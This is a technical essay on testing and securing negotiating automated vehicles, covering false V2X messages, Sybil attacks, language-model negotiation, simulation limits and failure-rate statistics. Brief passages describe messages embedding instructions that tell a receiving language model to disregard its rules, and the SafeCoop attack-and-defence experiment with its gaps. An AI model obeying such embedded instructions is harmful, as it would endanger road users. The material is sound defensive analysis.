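A warehouse server can answer requests much faster than a person, so average load is rarely the main concern. If 200 robots each request their next stretch of aisle every 10 seconds, the server receives 20 requests a second, well below the limit of a server that can handle 50. Testing what happens after an interruption is more important. The robots stop in the aisles, and employees walk in to find out what is wrong. If contact returns and all 200 robots start moving again, the employees are standing among them. The robots should therefore stay where they are until someone confirms that the floor is clear. Engineers also need to check where robots may stop, because one in a fire door's path could keep the door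 from closing.

Suppose a drone traffic service fails while 100 drones are in the air, each with 10 minutes of battery left. If the landing sites can take four drones a minute, only 40 can land in time. The service should limit the number in the air to 40 or arrange more places to land. Many drones respond to a lost link by climbing to a preset height and flying home. This is sensible for one drone, but if all the drones use the same height, their paths may cross with no one coordinating them. The service can prevent this by assigning different heights before take-off.

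A traffic service also needs a backup that does not share its faults. On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control shut down because it could not handle one airliner's plan. The backup ran the same software and received the same plan, so it shut down too. Staff had to process flight plans by hand and restrict traffic.

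## False messages and negotiation in natural language

The checks so far mostly rely on machines receiving true messages. Suppose C keeps driving at 30 m/s and tells A that it is 71 metres behind, which is just enough for A to change lanes. If C is only 51 metres behind, A will enter the lane with a gap 20 metres too short.

### Errors, stale messages and lies

The message contains an honest error if C's satellite receiver is off by 20 metres. It is stale if C measured the distance correctly but came 20 metres closer during the 4 seconds the message took to arrive. It is a lie if someone picked the number to make A pull out.

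A's software can't determine from the number which of these has happened, but each needs a different defence. Engineers can measure how large honest errors usually are and add a margin. Including the time of measurement in the message lets A recognise stale data. Neither defence is enough against a dishonest sender, which can give a false time and choose a distance just within the margin.

Researchers test detection software on collections of false messages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses one called VeReMi. In some of its messages, a car reports the same position every time, its true position shifted by a constant distance, or a new made-up position each time. Others contain random speeds, or correct data that the sender deliberately delayed. The constant shift is probably the hardest to notice, because the reported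 positions change just as a real car's would.

### What a digital signature proves

To sign a message, the sender's computer combines it with a secret key. The receiver checks the result with a matching public key, and a certificate from a trusted authority links that key to an enrolled vehicle. If the check succeeds, an enrolled sender signed the message and nobody has altered it since. But the check will also succeed if C's computer signs a message that gives the wrong distance.

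Signatures are still essential. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) reports stress tests with 50 drones per square kilometre. In a forgery test, the drones rejected all 166,744 invalid messages with authentication but accepted 163,874 without it. The paper distinguishes false messages from lost ones because a false message can create a commitment that nobody made, while a lost message only removes information.

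A signature stays valid when someone resends an old message, so receivers also have to check when the message was sent and whether they have seen it before. Signatures also don't protect against insiders. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) includes attackers who are enrolled senders and whose harmful messages carry valid signatures. A car with a faulty sensor can also send harmful messages with valid signatures, without any bad intent.

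### Comparing messages with the receiver's sensors

A receiver can test a sender's claims against its own measurements. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes two tests of a sender's claimed position. The receiver drops a message if the claimed position is out of radio range, or if the claimed distance differs too much from the distance estimated from the signal.

Such an estimate is rough, so the tolerance has to be wide. With an illustrative tolerance of 30% and an estimate of 50 metres, any claim between 35 and 65 metres passes. A lie of 15 metres would therefore pass, and that is enough to make an unsafe gap look safe. The test also fails for forwarded reports. If C passes on a warning from a truck, the signal can only be used to estimate C's distance, not the truck's.

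The researchers also tried having the receiver lower its trust in senders that failed a test. They gave this up because noise made honest senders fail too. The receiver now drops the message without lowering its trust in the sender.

A's radar can confirm the gap, but A can't verify how hard C can brake or whether C will do what it promised.

One way to limit the harm from false messages is to restrict what a car does in response to an unconfirmed one. In *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal let outside reports trigger only a gentle reduction in speed, and require confirmation from the car's own sensors for emergency braking and other decisive actions. Slowing down early still helps if the hazard is real. For example, a car that detects an obstacle 150 metres ahead must brake at 4.3 m/s² to stop in time if it is travelling at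 130 km/h, but at only 2.1 m/s² if a warning has already slowed it to 90 km/h.

Hasan and colleagues consider the ways a hazard report can be wrong and conclude that the car is never less safe than it would be without the system. If the reported hazard doesn't exist, the car slows down unnecessarily and then speeds up again. If nobody reports a real hazard, the car's safety is unchanged. If the hazard is closer than reported, the car has at least begun to slow.

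That is convincing for one car, but a sender that kept reporting false hazards could slow down a whole motorway, and gentle braking at the front of a line can become hard braking further back. The rule also fits negotiation imperfectly. It lets messages make a car more careful but never less, whereas C's promise is useful because it lets A accept a shorter gap. A could ignore C's declared braking rate and assume 5 m/s², which would add 15 metres to the gap it needs, but it would still depend on C not speeding up.

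### Forged identities and majority votes

When A can't see something, it can compare reports from several senders. If three cars report that the lane behind C is clear and one reports a truck, A could go with the majority. This protects against a single faulty sensor if the other three cars could have seen a truck there, but the majority will be wrong if the truck is real and was hidden from them.

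Voting also requires each sender to be a separate vehicle. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as several vehicles, so an attacker with four identities can outvote three honest cars. Adding honest cars helps only until the attacker creates more identities. Certificates limit the number of identities, but vehicles often sign messages under changing pseudonyms to protect their owners' privacy, which makes it harder to tell whether two senders are the same car.

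Receivers can look for physical evidence instead. Dewangan and Msahli mention methods that compare how radio signals reach the receiver, since several "cars" whose signals take the same path probably share one transmitter. When a receiver counts votes, it should include only senders that it has some evidence are distinct from one another. If it gives more weight to the cars nearest the danger, it should use positions it has checked, because a liar can claim to be close.

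### Why researchers want cars to talk

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read and write ordinary sentences. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*, argue that cars should use them to communicate. In a sentence of under 100 bytes, a car can report that it is slowing down because of an unsteady cyclist. Sending the same information as raw sensor data would take megabytes.

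The other main argument for natural language is that cars from different makers could understand it. Some cooperative systems exchange the internal data of their neural networks, which another company's network can't interpret. Even two networks of the same design can differ subtly if they were trained on different data, and the combination may then fail without any error message. A person, or any car with a suitable language model, could read a message written in sentences.

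Natural language has an advantage over standard messages when something happens that they have no field for, such as a mattress sliding off a roof rack. The bandwidth argument for it is weaker, because Gao and colleagues' own comparison shows that lists of detected objects also fit comfortably within the capacity of current radios. A support message with a gap length and an expiry time is also shorter than a sentence.

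### What free text does to the checks

The three-message protocol is easy to check because each car can receive only a few kinds of message. With free text, nobody can list the possible messages, so a model checker can't go through them. Engineers also have to deal with several new sources of error:

- **Viewpoint:** If A reports a motorcycle "on the left" to a car coming the other way, the motorcycle is on that car's right.
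- **Vagueness:** C may offer to make room "shortly", but A needs a time in seconds.
- **Variation:** A language model may answer the same question differently the next time, so one successful test shows little.
- **Embedded instructions:** A false number in a speed field is only a false number. A sentence can also tell the receiving model to disregard its rules, and the model may comply.

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy for the viewpoint problem. A language model turns each phrase into an object, a distance, an angle and a confidence value. The system then uses geometry to recalculate the distance and angle from the receiver's position and heading, and a model writes a new sentence from the result. This does not remove vagueness in the original message. In the paper's examples, "nearby" becomes 4 metres in one place and 5 in another, both with a confidence of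 0.3.

### The SafeCoop experiment

SafeCoop also tests how false messages affect cars that cooperate in natural language. It uses 32 critical scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, each with four connected cars that share descriptions of the scene and their intentions. The simulation paused until every model had answered, so slow answers did not affect the driving.

The driving score is the share of the route a car completes, reduced for each collision or other infraction. Collisions in the table are per kilometre.

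| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions | Pedestrian collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 55.94 | 72% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| No cooperation | 34.72 | 56% | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Disrupted connections | 39.60 | 58% | 1.49 | 0.88 |
| Delayed or repeated messages | 42.30 | 58% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Falsified content | 30.31 | 43% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Falsified content, with defence | 51.27 | 63% | 0.49 | 0.40 |

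Cars that received falsified messages did worse than cars that did not cooperate at all, mainly because they didn't get as far. At least in these scenarios, they hit other vehicles about as often as cars that received true messages.

The defence runs three checks, each using a language model. One looks for dangerous content in the text, another compares the description with the car's camera image, and the third compares it with other senders' messages and the same sender's earlier reports. Each check gives a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most suspicious, and the car ignores the sender if the average is above 2.5.

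Averaging the three scores is questionable because a dangerous instruction could pass if it matches the camera image. For example, a message that scores 5 on the first check and 1 on the other two averages 2.3, which is enough to pass. It would be safer to let any one check reject a message.

The defence was worst at recognising delayed and repeated messages. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed attackers and false alarms, was 33% for these messages and 62% for falsified content. The text of an old message is unobjectionable, so it gives a language model little sign that the message is late or repeated. Ordinary code can check for this by comparing signed times and sequence numbers, without a language model.

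Adding forged identities raised the driving score from 30.31 to 35.13 with three forged senders and to 37.78 with ten, although it should have strengthened the attack. The researchers suspected that longer input gives the model more computation. To test this, they replaced the messages with meaningless dots, and 4,096 dots raised the score of a car without cooperation from 34.72 to 40.02. This was a quarter of the improvement from real cooperation, so some of the benefit of communication may not depend on the content of the messages.

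### Dependence on messages

Cars with disrupted connections hit other vehicles 1.49 times per kilometre, compared with 1.04 for cars that never cooperated. They also hit more pedestrians but fewer fixed objects. Their overall score was slightly better because they completed more of the route.

The researchers don't explain this. Perhaps a car that receives some messages assumes that any road user not mentioned in them is absent, a mistake that a car without a radio can't make. The table gives averages without error bars, so the difference could partly be chance, and the experiment mixed partial losses of messages with complete ones. Still, the result contradicts the common assumption that a cooperative car without messages performs no worse than an ordinary car.

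Engineers should test that assumption by running the same car with a full connection, an unreliable one and none. If the unreliable connection gives the worst result, the car should stop using messages once too many go missing, and keep greater distances while driving without them.

### How long the models take

The defence in SafeCoop took between 0.7 and 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, which is longer than the 20 to 500 milliseconds the paper gives as the real-time requirement. The best detector, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the fastest, while GPT-4.1 mini was just as fast but nearly useless at detection.

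*SwarmDrive* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats time limits more carefully than earlier work. Its cars approach a crossing with a blocked view, where they have roughly 150 to 250 milliseconds to react. A model in a remote data centre would take 510 milliseconds, so each car runs a small model on board and, when uncertain, asks nearby cars for help. They send back probabilities for a fixed set of actions, and the car ignores any that arrive after 200 milliseconds. With an assumed future 6G radio link, decisions took 151 milliseconds and 94% of simulated runs succeeded, compared with 69% for a car on its own. With a conventional link, decisions took 219 milliseconds and the success rate fell to 84%.

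*CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lets cars hold a longer conversation. The study found that models tended to be overconfident, and each car kept proposing its own plan until the negotiation stalled. When each car proposed several options and got feedback on them, the share of negotiations that reached agreement rose from 34% to 86%. The success rate in simulated lane changes was 63%, compared with 50% for the best earlier system. Newer models may do better, but putting a model more than twice as large into the earlier system did not change its lane-change score.

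The average negotiation took 9.5 seconds, but C's promise in the running example lasts only 6 seconds. The table shows how much closer C would get to A during each system's response time, at 5 metres per second.

| System | Response time | C comes closer by |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, with 6G | 0.15 s | 0.8 m |
| Mondal and colleagues, approval | 0.34 s | 1.7 m |
| Mondal and colleagues, revised plan | 0.69 s | 3.5 m |
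| SafeCoop's defence | 0.7–3.1 s | 4–16 m |
| Huang and colleagues | 9.5 s | 48 m |

CoLMIN also has a weakness in how it accepts plans. A plan's score is 50% safety, 30% willingness to cooperate and 20% efficiency, and a plan passes if it scores at least 0.85. A plan with a safety score of 0.7 can therefore pass if it has perfect scores for cooperation and efficiency. If no plan passes after three rounds, the cars use the best one so far. The three-message protocol's rule is safer because no lane change happens without agreement.

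### Language proposes, a checked protocol commits

Many recent designs let a language model suggest what to do while a conventional program decides whether the machine may do it. *MIND-CAVs* (Mondal, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, shown in the table's second and third rows. A model in each car proposes a manoeuvre, and a model in a roadside server approves, revises or rejects it. A fixed program then compares the plan with all the plans already approved. If two cars would be too close together in the same lane, the program changes the server's answer to a rejection. A car that gets no answer in time stays in its lane and slows down.

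In simulated lane changes, this system was faster than the alternatives, including one that served cars in order of arrival. But each scenario involved only two cars and ten runs. The simplest scenario had no distance violations, but ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about one in four. In the other two scenarios, the cars came within 5 metres of each other even though the program had checked every plan. The response times are estimates, and the researchers acknowledge having no formal guarantees. The program also relies on the positions that cars report, so it does not protect against false ones.

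Correcting a plan for safety can also undo what the machines agreed. In *Safe and Interpretable Multimodal Path Planning for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2026), cars in a simulated car park negotiate in words. A model then translates the result into a program in a small language with five operations, such as waiting or adding a point to the path. A verifier deletes any line that would cause a collision. This makes the path safer, but it may no longer match what the car promised the other. The verifier should therefore send any changes to the other car before either moves.

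A correctly formatted plan can still have the wrong meaning. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn an operator's commands into structured plans for 20 simulated robots. Between 70% and 87% of responses passed the checks, depending on the model and its settings. In one case, the operator asked for a column and got a valid plan that placed the robots side by side. In another, the system reported that all the robots had arrived while one was still at its starting position, because a revised plan had dropped that robot from the list and the program checked only the robots on the list. Tuzov and colleagues recommend comparing the outcome with the original command.

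Robots use simpler versions of the same division. In *HEROIC* (2026), each message starts with a fixed tag, followed by free text. The language model reads the whole message, but the fast control layer reads only tags and coordinates. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes robots that discuss which of them enters a narrow passage first. A separate controller prevents collisions, and a fixed rule decides the order if the robots can't agree.

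For the lane change, the division could work like this:

1. A's language model explains that its lane is blocked and asks to move over. C's model replies, and they may discuss alternatives.
2. A's model fills in a standard declaration. From here on, only standard messages count, and nothing the models said earlier commits either car.
3. The cars' fixed programs complete the three-message exchange as before, with C's promise and A's own check of the gap.

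The conversation doesn't reduce C's 6 seconds, because the promise starts only at step 3, but C gets closer while the models talk. If they talk for 9.5 seconds while C stays at 30 m/s, they have to start when C is about 119 metres behind to leave a gap of 71 metres. In practice, cars would have to settle most lane changes with standard messages and keep conversation for slow or unusual situations, such as the standoff in Austin.

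It is not yet clear how much negotiating in natural language helps. SafeCoop compares cars that talk to each other with cars that don't communicate, and Huang and colleagues left conventional methods of joint planning out of their comparison. A fair test would compare natural language with a good fixed protocol in the same scenarios and count the time each takes.

Step 2 can also lose information. Suppose C's model replies that C can make room but is towing a trailer that has started to sway. The standard message may have no field for the trailer. If it doesn't, C's software should refuse, because A's program would calculate the gap as if the trailer weren't there.

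## Simulation and trials with mixed fleets

A proof about a protocol or a gap covers every case that its assumptions allow, but people have to choose those assumptions. The gap of 51 metres is enough if C starts to brake within 0.5 seconds and A's radar measures the distance correctly. A simulator runs the cars' own software in a simulated world, where engineers can add realistic errors to the radar readings, delay messages and have a van pull out between A and C.

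### What simulation adds to proofs

Simulation can show how much imperfect conditions worsen driving. Heß and colleagues' protocol is safe however late a message arrives, but the proof doesn't show how much worse the cars drive when messages are late. Wang and colleagues measured this for their roadside unit, which sends a safe path to any car that is about to cause trouble. With perfect radio, one driving system had a driving score of 92 out of 100. The score fell to 90 when messages were 250 milliseconds late and to 83 when they were 500 milliseconds late, which was still higher than the 71 it had without the roadside unit.

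Simulation cannot show that a failure is impossible, because it covers only the runs that engineers carry out and includes only the effects that somebody has programmed. If the simulated radar never mistakes a guard rail for a car, no number of runs will show what A does after such a mistake.

Simulations can also represent time inaccurately. *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated traffic in steps of 0.2 seconds in most of its experiments. C covers 6 metres in that time, so a simulation with steps this long could easily miss the 0.05-second overlap that a model checker would find in the lane change. SafeCoop's simulator left out the language models' delay altogether.

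### The order of tests

Engineers should start with the tests that cover the most cases at the lowest cost and risk, and move to the next stage only if the results fall within limits they set before testing. If they set the limits afterwards, they tend to choose ones that fit the results.

| Stage | What engineers test in the lane change | What should stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Messages, time limits and gaps | A reachable state violates a constraint, or a car can wait forever |
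| Simplified simulation | Many thousands of runs with random delays, losses and braking rates | A run contradicts something the model proved |
| Detailed simulation | Both makers' real software, with simulated sensors, tyres and traffic | The gap falls below the calculated minimum, or the software responds differently from the model |
| Scaled or closed-track trials | Real machines, at low speed first | A measured delay, braking rate or sensor error lies outside the simulated range |
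| Limited service | A few cars on one road in good weather | A collision, an unexplained broken agreement, or more interventions than the limit allows |

Engineers should not move on to the next stage when the results of two stages disagree, even if nothing dangerous happened. Suppose the simulations assumed that C starts to brake within 0.5 seconds, but on the track it takes 0.8. The trial may pass without incident, but C needs a gap of 60 metres rather than 51, and every earlier run used the wrong figure. Engineers then have to correct the model and repeat the earlier stages. After a failure, they should go back to the earliest stage that could have revealed it and add the case there.

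Regulators leave much of this to manufacturers. A United Nations forum adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The proposal for the global version requires virtual, track and real-world testing (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), and virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). But according to a March meeting record published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service. If the makers of A and C each set their own limits, a pair of cars could meet one company's standard and fail the other's.

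### Counting the combinations

Suppose six makers each have four software versions on the road, giving 24 variants. Two cars of the same variant can also meet, so there are 276 pairs of different variants and 24 same-variant pairs, or 300 in all. There are 2,600 possible groups of three.

The lane change needs more tests than there are pairs of variants, because a variant that works well as A may work badly as C. With 24 variants for each role, there are 576 arrangements. Testing each arrangement in ten five-minute track runs would take 480 hours, or 60 eight-hour days.

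Updates make it unmanageable to test every arrangement on the track. When a new version replaces an old one, it has to be tried in both roles with every variant, which means 47 arrangements and about five days on the track. If all six makers released an update every month, the tests would take more than 29 working days a month.

Engineers therefore have to choose which pairs to test on the track, but they can simulate all 576 arrangements first. They can start with the pairs that will meet most often, based on sales figures and the share of cars on each version. They should add pairs whose specifications differ on a point the hazard analysis found dangerous, such as when a promise begins or whether a roadside order overrides an agreement. Even if they rarely meet, these pairs should get more runs than common pairs without such a difference.

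Testing variants in groups can save time too. A carefully chosen set of 96 groups of three covers all 276 pairs of different variants. But there are 2,024 possible groups of three different variants, so this set would miss about 95% of the hazards that arise only with one particular trio.

Makers could also test against a shared set of artificial partners that comply with the standard but are awkward to deal with. One could reply as late as the protocol allows, and another could brake as weakly as its declaration permits. Makers should record which behaviours have occurred, as well as which variants have interacted. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) defines behaviour coverage as a measure of how rigorously a simulation explores different behaviours. For the lane change, engineers could count refusals, late replies and cancellations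 at each point of the manoeuvre.

### Why testing a fleet only against itself misleads

The easiest partner to find for testing a car is a copy of itself, since the maker already has the software. Tests with copies are good at finding ties, in which the cars all wait for each other. *Drivora* (2026), a tool for testing driving software, found a deadlock among three cars running the same system, which no test with a single automated car could have shown.

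However, copies also share the same errors of interpretation. For example, two copies of C always use the same rule for when a promise takes effect, so a mismatch appears only when C meets another maker's car.

Driving software that learns by practising against itself has a similar problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained software for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, without any human driving data. The simulated cars negotiated intersections without collisions in scenarios the researchers constructed, but on other benchmarks they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

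*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) checked for this by testing its trained software among recorded human traffic that did not react to it, and also among software from separate training runs. The improvements held in both tests. The second test is still easier than driving among another company's cars, because the separate runs used the same training method and differed only in their random starting points.

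### The InterDrive benchmark

Liu and colleagues created InterDrive to test several automated cars together. Like SafeCoop, it runs in CARLA. It has ten types of scenario, based on a US classification of pre-crash situations. Four involve crossing an intersection, four merging into one lane and two changing lanes. The routes overlap heavily so that the cars get in each other's way. The researchers produced 92 tasks by varying the routes, the obstacles and the number of cars, which ranges from two to eight.

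Besides the driving score, InterDrive reports the two factors that determine it: route completion and an infraction score that starts at 1 and falls with each collision. It also reports the success rate, which is the share of tasks with a perfect driving score.

Lane changes were the hardest group of tasks. The researchers' own system, whose cars negotiate in natural language, succeeded in 80% of all tasks but only 50% of lane changes. A system with fixed traffic rules succeeded in 72% of all tasks and 25% of lane changes. None of the other five systems completed any lane-change task perfectly. One of them, LMDrive, had few collisions, but its cars often stopped because two of them were each giving way to the other.

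The driving score alone doesn't distinguish a deadlock from a collision, so Wang and colleagues counted them separately when they used 46 of InterDrive's routes. The driving system Autoware had only two collisions but 21 deadlocks, and covered less than half of its planned distance.

Counting collisions and deadlocks separately also showed that adding a safety program to each car reduced collisions but increased deadlocks. With the driving system UniAD, collisions fell from 142 to 25, while deadlocks doubled from 9 to 18. With another system, VAD, deadlocks rose from 1 to 16.

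InterDrive has several gaps as a test of negotiation:

- **Identical cars:** In Wang and colleagues' main runs, every automated car on a route used the same driving system.
- **No measure of agreements:** A car can break a promise and still get a perfect score if nobody hits it.
- **Dependence on the computer:** When Liu and colleagues counted the time their system took to answer, its score for merging fell by only 6.6%. On Wang and colleagues' computers, one planning step of the same system took 4.8 seconds on average, during which C would come 24 metres closer to A.
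- **Few lane changes:** Only eight of the 46 routes are lane changes, so one failure changes the success rate by 12.5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues ran one mixed fleet, with three driving systems in roughly equal numbers. Without the roadside unit, it had 51 collisions, 6 deadlocks and 18 cases of a car stalling needlessly. When every car used the same system, the averages across the three systems were 59 collisions, about 8 deadlocks and 12 stalls. Mixing the systems therefore reduced collisions and deadlocks but increased stalls, and the separate tests would not have predicted this pattern. The experiment provides little evidence about incompatible agreements, though, because none of the three systems negotiates.

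### How many clean runs are enough

If a manoeuvre fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, provided the runs are independent. For small *p*, this is close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>. Statisticians look for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

*e*<sup>−*np*</sup> = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If engineers run 300 lane changes without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million fail, they need about three million lane changes without a failure. If exactly one fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

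A limit of one failure per million lane changes is not especially strict. If a million cars each made ten negotiated lane changes a day, about ten of those changes would fail every day.

Three million lane changes on a track would take more than 11 years, even at one every two minutes, day and night. A hundred computers that each simulate a lane change in 20 seconds would finish in a week. Small benchmarks also provide far too few runs. With Wang and colleagues' roadside unit, one driving system completed all eight lane-change routes perfectly, but eight runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

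The bound also applies only to the mixture of cars in the test. A pair of variants that accounts for one encounter in 100,000 could fail one time in ten and add only one failure per million encounters to the total. If engineers spread three million runs evenly over the 576 arrangements, each gets about 5,200, and the bound for any one arrangement is then no lower than about one in 1,700. After an update to either car's software, the old runs are weaker evidence.

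### Why simulated runs are not independent evidence about the road

Three million runs in one simulator all use the same models of tyres, radar and radio. If the radar model leaves out an effect of heavy rain, every run leaves it out. The 3/*n* bound then applies only to the failure rate in the simulator, and repeating the runs doesn't improve the estimate of the failure rate on the road.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator lacks some effect that makes one lane change in 1,000 fail. That possibility alone adds ten failures per million lane changes (0.01 × 0.001) to the expected rate. This is ten times the target, and a billion more runs in the same simulator would not reduce it.

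A second simulator helps check the first if a different team built it from different measurements, although both may still rely on the same textbook formula for tyres. A better check is to predict the result of a track trial before running it. If the simulator predicts a smallest gap of 30 metres between the cars and the measured gap is 24, engineers have found a discrepancy that more simulation would not have revealed.

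### Searching for failures on purpose

Most random simulation runs are uneventful, so engineers can find more problems with a directed search, in which a program uses the results so far to choose more dangerous cases.

Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, combined such a search with formal models. They studied workstations where a person and a robot arm work together, but the method would suit negotiating vehicles too. It has two layers:

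1. Engineers describe the person and the robot as automata and mark the dangerous states, such as the person reaching into the workspace while the robot is running.
2. An algorithm computes every sequence of events that can lead to a marked state. The model leaves out how long events take, so the algorithm includes sequences that real timing might rule out.
3. Engineers keep only the person's actions from each sequence and replay them in a detailed simulator. The simulated robot then reacts by itself, with its real stopping time.
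4. The simulator scores the danger from the robot's speed, its distance from the person and the force of any collision.

The third step makes the second layer useful. If engineers also prescribed the robot's stop, the robot would always stop before the person arrived. In the lane change, they would prescribe a lost message and a braking vehicle ahead, and leave the simulated cars to brake or abandon the manoeuvre.

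In the simpler workstation, a laser scanner stops the robot when the worker comes close, and the worker can override the scanner. The model had 90 states. Computing the dangerous behaviour took no more than a second, while 500 simulation runs took about half an hour. Limited to 500 runs, the two-layer method found a significantly larger number of dangerous sequences than random sampling or a directed search in the simulator alone.

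The two layers did not always agree:

| | Simpler workstation | More complex workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous in both | 22 | 44 |
| Dangerous only in the simulator (missed alarm) | 1 | 11 |
| Dangerous only in the formal model (false alarm) | 0 | 39 |

False alarms waste simulation time. Missed alarms are worse, because the method never passes those hazardous sequences to the simulator. Huck and colleagues found some of them only with the simulator-only search, so there may be others that no search found. In one, the worker leaned over the workpiece and accidentally pressed the start button with an elbow, and the robot hit the worker's head. The method missed this sequence because the formal model didn't include elbows. The researchers suggest dividing the budget between the two-layer method and a search that doesn't depend on the model, which seems wise for vehicles as well.

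*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for failures among several automated cars. To show why this is needed, it gives an example of three tests in which two cars start from the same positions. Each car avoids a collision when the other follows a fixed program, but they collide when both drive themselves and react to each other.

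The testing tool EVITA evolves scenarios over many generations. It changes the cars' starting points, speeds and destinations, and keeps the scenarios in which the cars most often change their plans because of something around them. Selection also favors scenarios with new kinds of plan change and scenarios with fewer cars, since having fewer cars makes the failures easier to understand. In tests of the Baidu Apollo driving software, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types. DoppelTest, an earlier tool that searches directly for collisions and broken traffic rules, found 30 collisions of 4 types.

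Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The Apollo results don't quite fit this conclusion, because DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA but found fewer types of collision. EVITA's advantage may therefore come partly from something other than varied interactions. Each test used copies of a single driving system, and the cars did not exchange messages.

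Engineers cannot use the results of a directed search in the 3/*n* formula. The search targets dangerous cases, so 53 collisions do not indicate how often cars would collide in ordinary traffic.

### The robot cloakroom

Few studies have examined the same group of machines at every level from formal model to hardware. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) does so for five small robots that fetch items in a cloakroom. The robots wander at random until they find one of three carriers, lift it and take it to a delivery area. The room measures 3.7 by 3.7 metres and has a fire exit in one corner.

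The safety requirements came from AERoS, an assurance process for robot swarms. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the exit, and no more than one may be in the amber zone around the red zone. Robots can wander into the corner without malfunctioning, and several there at once could block people's escape.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simplified simulator, 10 in a detailed one and 5 with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built formal models from the simulation data for the model checker PRISM. The robots failed to meet the requirement at every level. In the model based on the simplified simulator, a robot was already in the red zone at step 11 of 200.

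The levels disagreed about how bad the problem was. The table shows the average time per trial.

| Situation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The simplified simulator's results were even more optimistic. In the formal models, a robot was in the red zone in 14 of 200 steps with data from the simplified simulator and in 46 with data from the detailed one. The simplified simulator assumed that robots recognise every object correctly, and it removed carriers once the robots had delivered them.

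The rule banned crowding in the amber zone entirely, so the detailed simulation failed with 11 seconds of it and the real robots failed with 44. If the rule had allowed up to 30 seconds per trial, the simulation would have passed and the real robots would still have failed. A simulated lane change that only just meets its limit therefore needs a track trial more urgently than one that fails outright.

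Five trials are too few to say how large the gap is, and the researchers expect it to shrink with more trials. The cameras tracking the robots also lost track of them at times, once for 22.8 seconds. The agreement between the levels is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formal models took their numbers from the simulators and their results could hardly have differed. Only the trials with real robots could have shown that both were wrong.

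Building the models still helped the designers. Model checking showed that the robots spent more time avoiding things than working, which could become a livelock. The engineers who did the checking also noticed that the simplified simulator had no separate state for delivering a carrier, so the designers added one.

### Trials between makers

Makers of V2X radios regularly test their equipment together. At an event described by ETSI (2024), makers of on-board units, roadside units and security certificate systems checked whether they had understood the standards the same way. A press release from SAESOL Tech (2025), a security supplier, reports that 25 organisations attended a similar event in Michigan in 2025. These tests can show that one company's radio cannot read another's messages, but they would probably miss a disagreement about when a promise begins.

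That requires the cars to carry out a manoeuvre. The cut-in that Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu tested on a proving ground is similar to the lane change of A and C, and their tests showed that such a negotiation can work in real time. But even 50 cut-ins without a failure would leave the upper bound on the failure rate at 6%. There still seem to be no public trials in which cars from rival manufacturers negotiate with each other.

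Delivery drones are further ahead. According to the FAA's *UFT Final Report*, several companies that provide drone traffic services took part in a field test from July 2022 to April 2023. Wing, a drone operator, says different companies first made operational flights in shared US airspace in June 2024. A second demonstration followed that November, and daily operation came later.

Wing and its competitor Flytrex now fly from sites 1.36 miles apart in Wylie, Texas, DroneDJ (2026) reports. The companies' off-board systems negotiate by exchanging planned flights and adjusting the paths automatically. They use ASTM F3548-21, which DRONELIFE identifies as a common industry standard. In January 2026, the FAA's evaluation included 17 service providers and operators, according to Unmanned Airspace.

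CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers, puts the traffic at around 5,000 flights a day. If every flight involved one negotiation with another company, three million negotiations would take 600 days. Many flights probably never come near a competitor's drone, so it would likely take much longer.

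## Deciding on release and monitoring the assumptions afterwards

After the trials, somebody has to decide whether A and C may negotiate on public roads. Engineers set out the grounds for that decision in a safety case, which contains a claim about safety, an argument for the claim, evidence for each step of the argument, and the assumptions on which the evidence depends. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez et al., 2024) describes a safety case as a single account that brings together a vast amount of material to support decisions about risk.

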